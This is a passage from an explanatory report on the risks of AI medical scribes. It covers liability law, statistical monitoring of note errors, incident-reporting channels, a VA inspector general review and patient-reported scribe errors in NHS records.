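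The patient could argue that the hospital bought the scribe without testing it, ignored reports of missing allergies, or scheduled clinics so tightly that nobody could check the notes. The AI committee's records would help the hospital if they showed that it had tested the scribe and acted on the results, but would hurt it if they showed that it had known of a fault and not responded. That risk is a poor reason not to keep records, since a hospital without them would struggle to prove that it had taken any care.

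In England, a state-backed scheme covers clinical negligence claims against NHS trusts, so an employed doctor rarely pays the damages personally. The professional regulator can still investigate the doctor.

### Contracts that shift the risk to the hospital

Software contracts often make the customer responsible for checking the output, limit what the vendor has to pay, and sometimes require the customer to cover claims against the vendor. Suppose the scribe costs $300,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the hospital settles the allergy case for $2 million, it can recover at most $300,000 from the vendor, even if the software was entirely at fault.

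Such a clause divides costs between the hospital and the vendor but does not normally bind the patient, who never signed it. The hospital should ask the vendor to raise the cap on injury claims and to cover claims caused by defects in its software. It should also resist any wording that treats a clinician's signature as proof that the software worked. A small hospital may not get these terms, but it will at least know how much insurance it needs.

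### Product liability in the United States

Product liability law lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product, in many states without proving negligence. The traditional definition of a product covers physical goods, and courts disagree about whether it includes software.

A scribe vendor would probably argue that it told clinicians to check every note. Drug and device makers have a similar defence, the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which they usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. The defence is weaker if the patient challenges the product's design rather than the warning. Experiments showing that doctors miss errors also make it harder for a vendor to argue that it could not have foreseen a doctor missing one.

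Federal law blocks many state injury claims over devices that have gone through the FDA's premarket approval. A plain AI scribe stays outside device law and has no such approval, so its vendor lacks this protection.

### The EU directive that applies from December 9, 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, but a substantial update can bring an older scribe under the new rules. The changes that matter most here are:

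- Software is a product, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud, and this includes AI.
- The patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not negligence.
- A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the vendor refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the patient shows that it is likely.
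- The vendor cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.

The directive also weakens the vendor's argument about review. If a defect and a doctor's mistake together caused the injury, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the vendor owes the patient. The vendor may still seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

But the patient first has to show that the scribe was defective. The vendor can argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect drafts from a product that comes with an instruction to check them. It might also argue that the fault lay in information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that printing wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A scribe differs because the software itself produces the mistake, but the court has not settled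 the point.

Patients will rely on their own country's version of the directive, so they could remain under the older rules for a while if their country implements it late. The directive does not apply in Great Britain. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

### What courts have and have not decided

The best-known lawsuits over AI scribes concern consent to recording and access to the audio, not injuries from wrong notes. The closest rulings on injury involve other kinds of software.

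| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a hospital be negligent in its own right? | Yes, in many US states |
| Can a patient sue over the design of clinical software? | A US appeals court let one such claim proceed in *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), which concerned a hospital ordering system |
| Is a chatbot a product in US law? | A federal judge in Florida let design claims against Character.AI, a consumer chatbot company, proceed in 2025; the parties later settled |
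| How carefully must a clinician check an AI draft? | No widely reported ruling |
| Does the clinician's signature protect the vendor? | No widely reported ruling on scribes |
| How should the clinician, hospital and vendor divide the damages? | No widely reported ruling on scribes |

Until courts answer the last three questions, the hospital should budget as if it will pay. It should also ask its malpractice insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers AI-drafted notes and, separately, diagnoses suggested by "insights".

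## Monitoring a tool in use and reporting incidents

A hospital tests one version of an AI scribe in the clinics that try it first. Once the scribe is in general use, both the software and its users change, and the notes can get worse without anyone noticing. Many hospitals can afford to audit 100 notes a month, but audits of that size take more than three months on average to detect a doubled error rate. Incident reports can reveal some problems that audits miss, but only if the person reporting knows that AI wrote the text and says so.

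### What changes after launch

The vendor may replace the AI scribe's language model, speech recognition or note template. An update could fix one error, such as inventing examination findings for telephone appointments, but introduce another, such as omitting allergies. The hospital should therefore run its staged test recordings through the scribe again after every update.

Updates can also add functions. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) advise hospitals to ask vendors about every product update, particularly when a vendor adds AI to a product already in use. They warn that some staff may not realise that AI is part of their workflow. If an update switched on "insights" at the invented hospital, some doctors might mistake the suggestions for part of the ordinary record.

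The users change too. The first ones are often volunteers who like the tool and tolerate its faults. Later the scribe is used on a noisy ward, in a clinic with many interpreters, and by doctors who never wanted it.

A review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found that none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises the review without naming its authors and concludes that human oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live. This claim goes further than the finding, because 12 studies are a small sample and some researchers may have stopped writing at launch, before any later monitoring began. But if such monitoring were routine, at least one study would probably have described it.

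Hospitals also need to make clear who is responsible for monitoring. Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia, told Pulse+IT that hospitals often split responsibility among technical, operational and clinical leaders, and that this ambiguity is a clinical risk. Joyce and colleagues recommend naming the people who will review the results and manage updates, and the person who makes the final safety decisions. They also recommend that a separate team oversee the people who run the tool, with no one on both teams if possible. A small hospital may not have enough staff for that, but it can at least have someone other than the scribe's main champion judge the audits.

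### Signals to watch

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Audited error rate | How often notes disagree with the recording | Small samples react slowly |
| Edit rate | How much clinicians change the drafts | A fall can mean better drafts or less careful reading |
| Feedback button | Odd outputs, within hours | Captures only what a busy clinician notices and bothers to report |
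| Complaints and requests for corrections | Errors that patients recognise | Many patients never read their notes |
| Overrides of "insights" | Suggestions that clinicians reject | A wrong suggestion that everyone accepts leaves no trace |

Software can calculate the edit rate for every note, but the rate is hard to interpret unless the hospital also audits both the draft and the signed version of the same notes. For example, if 20% of drafts and 5% of signed notes have a serious fault, clinicians are fixing three quarters of the faulty drafts. If the share of signed notes with a serious fault later rises to 10%, faulty drafts may have doubled to 40% while clinicians still fix three quarters of them, which is a matter for the vendor. Or the drafts may be no worse, but clinicians now fix only half of the faulty ones, perhaps because their clinics have become busier.

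Clinician overrides are more useful for monitoring "insights". Luckraj, who led a national virtual care service that used AI in triage, called the service's feedback loop for overrides one of its most valuable safeguards. A sudden rise in overrides after an update is a good reason to review the suggestions. A steady fall could mean that the suggestions are improving or that clinicians have stopped questioning them.

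Joyce and colleagues suggest that low-risk tools may need only simple user feedback and occasional reviews. That is too little for a scribe, because user feedback tends to miss omissions. They also recommend setting safety thresholds before launch and deciding in advance what happens when the tool crosses one. Research offers little help in choosing those thresholds. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists the choice of which measurements should trigger action as a question for future studies.

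### A control chart for audited notes

A hospital can use a control chart to distinguish a real change in the number of faulty notes from chance variation. Each month, it checks the same number of randomly chosen notes, plots how many have a serious fault, and investigates if the count reaches a preset limit.

Suppose 5% of the invented hospital's signed notes have a fault that the hospital defines as serious. Samples of 100 notes would contain 5 such notes on average, but the count would vary from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of the square root of 100 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2.2. Control charts conventionally set the limit three standard deviations above the average, so the limit here is 11.5 and the alarm sounds at 12 flagged notes.

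If the true rate stays at 5%, the chance of reaching 12 in any month is about 0.4%, so this limit would cause a false alarm roughly once in 19 years. But if the true rate doubles to 10%, the chance of an alarm is only about 30% a month. Detection then takes 3.4 months on average, and there is a 12% chance that six months will pass without an alarm. At 10,000 notes a week, the hospital would sign about 7,300 extra faulty notes in those 3.4 months.

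The hospital can get a faster alarm by accepting more false ones or by checking more notes:

| Notes checked each month | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm each month | Chance of an alarm each month if the rate doubles | Average time to detect the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.4% | 30% | 3.4 months |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 55% | 1.8 months |
| 400 | 34 | 0.2% | 86% | 1.2 months |

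Lowering the limit to 10 looks worthwhile for most hospitals. It nearly halves the delay and causes one unnecessary investigation about every three years. Checking 400 notes works even better, but if two reviewers each spend ten minutes on a note, the monthly work rises from 33 hours to 133. A hospital without the staff time to do that every month could do it once after each major update, when a change is most likely.

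The hospital can also miss a slow deterioration if it looks at each month on the chart separately. Monthly counts of 9, 10, 11 and 10 all stay below 12, yet they add up to 40 faulty notes in 400, twice the 20 the hospital would expect. Chance alone would produce a total that high less than once in 10,000 times. A cumulative chart, which adds up each month's excess over the expected number, would detect this.

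An overall error rate can also hide a serious failure in one kind of visit. If telephone visits make up 5% of notes and an update causes errors in every one of them, the hospital's overall rate rises only from 5% to about 9.8%, and the chart would probably take over three months to signal the problem. It is therefore worth auditing a few extra notes from each high-risk kind of visit and plotting them separately.

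The hospital should combine several months of audits to estimate the baseline before it sets the alarm limit. If a first audit finds 5 faulty notes in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The hospital should also keep the review standard the same throughout, because a stricter reviewer could set off the alarm even if the scribe has not changed.

When monitoring triggers an alarm, the hospital should sort the flagged notes by software version, department and type of visit, then suspend the AI scribe wherever the faults cluster. Joyce and colleagues recommend having a substitute workflow ready for such a suspension. If the hospital has used the time saved to add appointments, doctors will have more patients than they can document without the scribe, so managers need to know which appointments they would cancel.

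### One wrong dose, and where to report it

A rheumatologist at the hypothetical hospital tells a patient to take 10 mg of methotrexate once a week. The AI scribe writes "once a day" and the doctor signs the note. Three weeks later, a colleague copies the dose into a new prescription. The patient takes the tablets daily and is admitted to hospital with a dangerously low blood count.

This is a *patient safety event*, meaning an error, near miss or unsafe condition that harmed or could have harmed a patient. If the colleague had noticed the dose was wrong before prescribing it, the event would still have been a near miss and worth reporting.

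The table assumes that the plain scribe is not a medical device.

| Channel | Who must report this event | Who may report it | Who sees the report | Where AI would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own system | Staff, under hospital policy | Any member of staff | The safety team and managers | Free text, unless the hospital adds a field |
| Patient Safety Organization (US) | Nobody | Hospitals and clinicians | The organisation; others get anonymised data | Questions on health software, or free text |
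| FDA device report | Nobody, unless a device may have contributed | Anyone | FDA; the public sees an edited version | Product name and description |
| Joint Commission | Nobody | The hospital, its staff, patients | The Joint Commission; the public sees totals | The hospital's account of the cause |
| Yellow Card (UK) | Nobody, unless the product is a device | Anyone | MHRA | Product name and description |
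| Patient safety event service (England) | NHS trusts, under their contract | NHS staff | The trust and national NHS bodies | Questions on software, or free text |

**The hospital's own system** comes first, because the other channels mostly depend on it. Medicare requires hospitals to track medical errors and analyse their causes. The safety team would probably file this event as a medication error, which is correct but doesn't show where the wrong dose came from. The colleague who copied the dose saw only a signed note, so the first report may not mention the scribe.

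Suppose a hospital finds a wrong methotrexate dose in an AI scribe's note three weeks after the visit. If the vendor deletes audio after a week, nobody can show whether the scribe misheard or the doctor misspoke. The safety team should still save the draft, the edit history and the software version, correct every copy of the dose, and search other methotrexate notes for similar errors.

**Patient Safety Organizations** collect reports from many hospitals and look for patterns. A 2005 federal law created them, and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) keeps the official list and publishes standard reporting forms. Reporting is voluntary. The law makes the reports confidential and generally keeps them out of lawsuits, although it does not protect the patient's medical record. Confidentiality encourages candour, but it also means another hospital using the same AI scribe may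 never learn the details. The reporting hospital has to tell the vendor separately.

The FDA would learn of this case only if someone reported it voluntarily. If "insights" had suggested the daily dose and was legally a device, the hospital would have ten working days to report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or a death to both the manufacturer and the FDA. The manufacturer would then normally have 30 days to submit its own report to the FDA. Whether federal law requires a report for the same injury can therefore depend on which function produced the sentence.

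State law may fill part of the gap. California hospitals must tell the state health department about deaths and serious disabilities associated with a medication error, usually within five days, whatever caused the error.

The Joint Commission calls an event that causes death or severe harm a "sentinel event". It expects accredited hospitals to analyse the causes within 45 working days but only encourages them to report the event. Reporting is also voluntary under the AI guidance it issued with CHAI.

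**In England**, a trust would record the event in NHS England's Learn from Patient Safety Events service, which covers all kinds of harm, whether or not the tool is a medical device. The trust would also have to tell the patient what happened, under the legal duty of candour. Yellow Card, the MHRA's scheme for medicines and devices, fits less well. The patient or a doctor could report the low blood count as a harmful effect of methotrexate, but the report would then be about the drug and would mention the scribe only in the description, if at all.

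One reporting channel is now designed for this kind of case. In August 2026 ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, widened its confidential Problem Reporting Network to include errors and near misses involving AI in patient care. The network accepts reports on AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). Reporting is voluntary, so the network's value depends on how many hospitals take part. The invented hospital should report the methotrexate case there, because ECRI may already have similar reports about the same product.

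### Adding AI to the hospital's form

Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, added an AI flag to its existing safety reports. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom works there, write that when someone flags an event, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool join the ordinary investigation. The reviewer records the severity, the cause and the steps taken. A separate log holds concerns that are not safety events, such as a confusing screen. Dashboards show leaders the number of problems by tool, location and severity, adjusted for scale.

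The invented hospital could easily copy this. It already has a reporting system, and one extra question ("Did AI write or suggest any of the information involved?") takes a few seconds to answer. The options should include "Don't know", because someone in the position of the colleague who copied the methotrexate dose often wouldn't know. To answer more accurately, staff need to see in the record which notes began as AI drafts.

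### The Veterans Affairs review

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found that the department's very large public health system had no such mark. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a January memorandum, first warned the department's health leaders that they had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) gave the full findings in June.

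The department gave staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and allowed them to use both with patient information. Nobody could measure how often staff used the tools for clinical work, but staff showed signs of strong interest. An internal discussion site about VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days. The inspectors found 135 prompts (instructions for the chatbot) on an app where staff shared them, and classed 79 as clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising. The department did not check the prompts or the text they produced.

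The department classified its ambient scribe, then in a pilot, as "high-impact" AI, a federal category that includes AI that is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on health. Federal policy therefore required the department to test the scribe before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its users and provide human oversight. None of these requirements applied to the chat tools, even though staff were using them to draft the same kind of document.

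VA leaders defended the difference by comparing the chat tools to search engines and stressing that users are responsible for how they use the tools. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text, such as a record entry based on a visit transcript. The inspectors are right about notes, but the comparison works slightly better for a doctor who asks a general question and then reads the sources. However, neither tool could search the web at the time.

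The leaders also had a policy reason. One told the inspectors that official guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". A memo from the White House budget office did tell agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy around AI, but it also required safeguards in proportion to the risk. A note drafted by a chatbot seems no less risky than one drafted by a purpose-built scribe.

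The department's patient safety centre had little part in any of this. Its AI lead reported meeting with the digital health office only once, and said that attempts to make contact had led to no joint work. In 2025 the centre asked for AI to be added to the list of causes on the safety reporting form, which the department shares with the military, but nobody reached a decision.

The inspectors then searched that reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence that the tools were safe. The form had no category for AI, and the AI lead explained that a safety manager might classify an event by what happened to the patient and never identify the software's role. The department also had no way to find records that staff had created with AI, so it could not go back and look for harm. The inspectors' own report, by contrast,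 discloses that the team used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence, and that people checked the results.

The inspector general made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health:

1. Review how staff use the chat tools, define which clinical uses are permissible, and assign responsibility for oversight.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as the scribe should also apply to the chat tools.
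3. Build AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report AI-related events.

The department agreed with the second and third recommendations, and agreed "in principle" with the first. It promised guidance on testing, monitoring and training, with penalties for inappropriate use. Since the January memo, it has given the patient safety centre a seat on an AI committee, and the centre plans to add an AI category to the reporting form. The target date for all three recommendations is April 2027, fifteen months after the first warning. The second recommendation is only for an evaluation, so the department could complete it and still decide against stronger safeguards.

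The review identified no patient whom the chat tools had harmed. It showed that the department would have struggled to find one.

### Errors that patients found in England

Patients can sometimes catch what these systems miss. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began looking into scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records, according to Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). At the end of August 2026 it publicised several cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes four:

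- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was left with a diagnosis she did not have.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to request a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
- A note said that the doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

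According to a press report reproduced in an online discussion of *Ambient AI in primary care*, the patient in the first case worked for the NHS. The hospital corrected the record only after she questioned it. She called the experience "very traumatising" and said staff had described the error as a typo. A patient without clinical training might have believed the diagnosis for months.

These cases show that serious errors reach real records in England, where 27 scribes are in use, Stanciuc reports. They don't show how often this happens, because the watchdog gathered them from people who came forward. The people least able to check their records may face the most errors. In *La transcription automatique en ses limites*, Guillaud (2026) reports that Charlotte Blease, who studies AI in health care at Uppsala University, says mistakes are more likely when several people are talking, the patient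 has a complex history, or the patient speaks little English.

A hospital could treat patients' corrections as monitoring data instead of clerical requests. It could send patients a link to the signed note, ask whether anything is wrong or missing, and pass the answers to whoever runs the audits. Patients who cannot read the note would need another way to respond, such as a phone call with an interpreter.

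### How much harm anyone has documented

Nobody has a reliable count of patients injured because of a scribe or chat tool. The demyelination case caused distress, and the other three could have led to wrong or missed treatment, but Stanciuc's account doesn't report physical injury in any of them. The UCLA and Kenyan trials found almost no harm linked to the tools they tested, which is fairly reassuring about common harms.

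The best survey evidence comes from ECRI, which asked 124 hospital leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance about the past year. Pennic reports that 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 9%, or about 11 people, confirmed that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care, and 35% were unsure whether this had happened. These figures are shares of leaders rather than error rates, and they cover all kinds of AI. An error that reaches a patient does not always cause harm. The 35% may be the most important figure, because these leaders are responsible for knowing about such errors.

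Errors in drafts are common, but reports of harm are rare. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, a US health system, said its evaluations found multiple errors in each patient encounter, including omissions of critical information, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. Clinicians presumably fix many of these errors, and many others don't matter. But weak reporting also explains part of the gap. Health systems capture only about half of all harm events, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. If a scribe contributed to 20 injuries a year, a hospital captured half of them, and one in five of those reports named the scribe, the hospital would have two reports a year linking the scribe to an injury.

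The available evidence therefore does not show that AI scribes are injuring many patients, and it does not support a vendor's claim that a lack of reports proves its product is safe.

### Reporting reform

Reformers have to decide what a reporting system is for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes the policy goal among seven dimensions of such a system. A system meant for learning works best if reports are confidential and nobody fears a lawsuit, while one meant to hold vendors to account has to name products and let outsiders see the results. In the US, Patient Safety Organizations roughly fit the first purpose and FDA device reports the second. FDA device reports don't cover plain AI scribes, so no public system routinely names the scribes involved in errors.

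Joyce and colleagues ask policymakers to consider legal protection for hospitals that share information about AI incidents, and to reward safety monitoring through Medicare's quality measures. Legal protection would probably produce more reports, but it should not stop an injured patient from getting the facts of their own case. Joyce and colleagues also point to an American College of Radiology registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at many hospitals and can detect trends sooner than one hospital could. A similar registry for AI scribes would need hospitals to agree on what counts as an error, and they are far from agreeing.

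In England, Healthwatch has asked regulators to set best-practice standards for AI scribes (Pickover, 2026, *Patients voice concern over GP AI transcription tools*). The National Commission proposed public safety records, but these would not include a plain scribe under the current definition of a device.

AHRQ is well placed to improve American reporting because it already publishes the forms that Patient Safety Organizations use. On October 7, 2026, it announced a Super Intelligence for Healthcare Improvement Initiative, with a prize competition to "transform healthcare evidence and data" (AHRQ, 2026). The competition might produce better ways to find AI errors in records, but it does not require hospitals to report them or vendors to label AI-generated text. Earlier in the year, the agency had ended a more direct effort, a call for research on how AI affects healthcare safety. The call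 opened in July 2024 (HigherGov, *Examining the Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Healthcare Safety (R18)*, 2024), and in March 2026 AHRQ issued a notice ending it early (reproduced by Granted AI under the same title).
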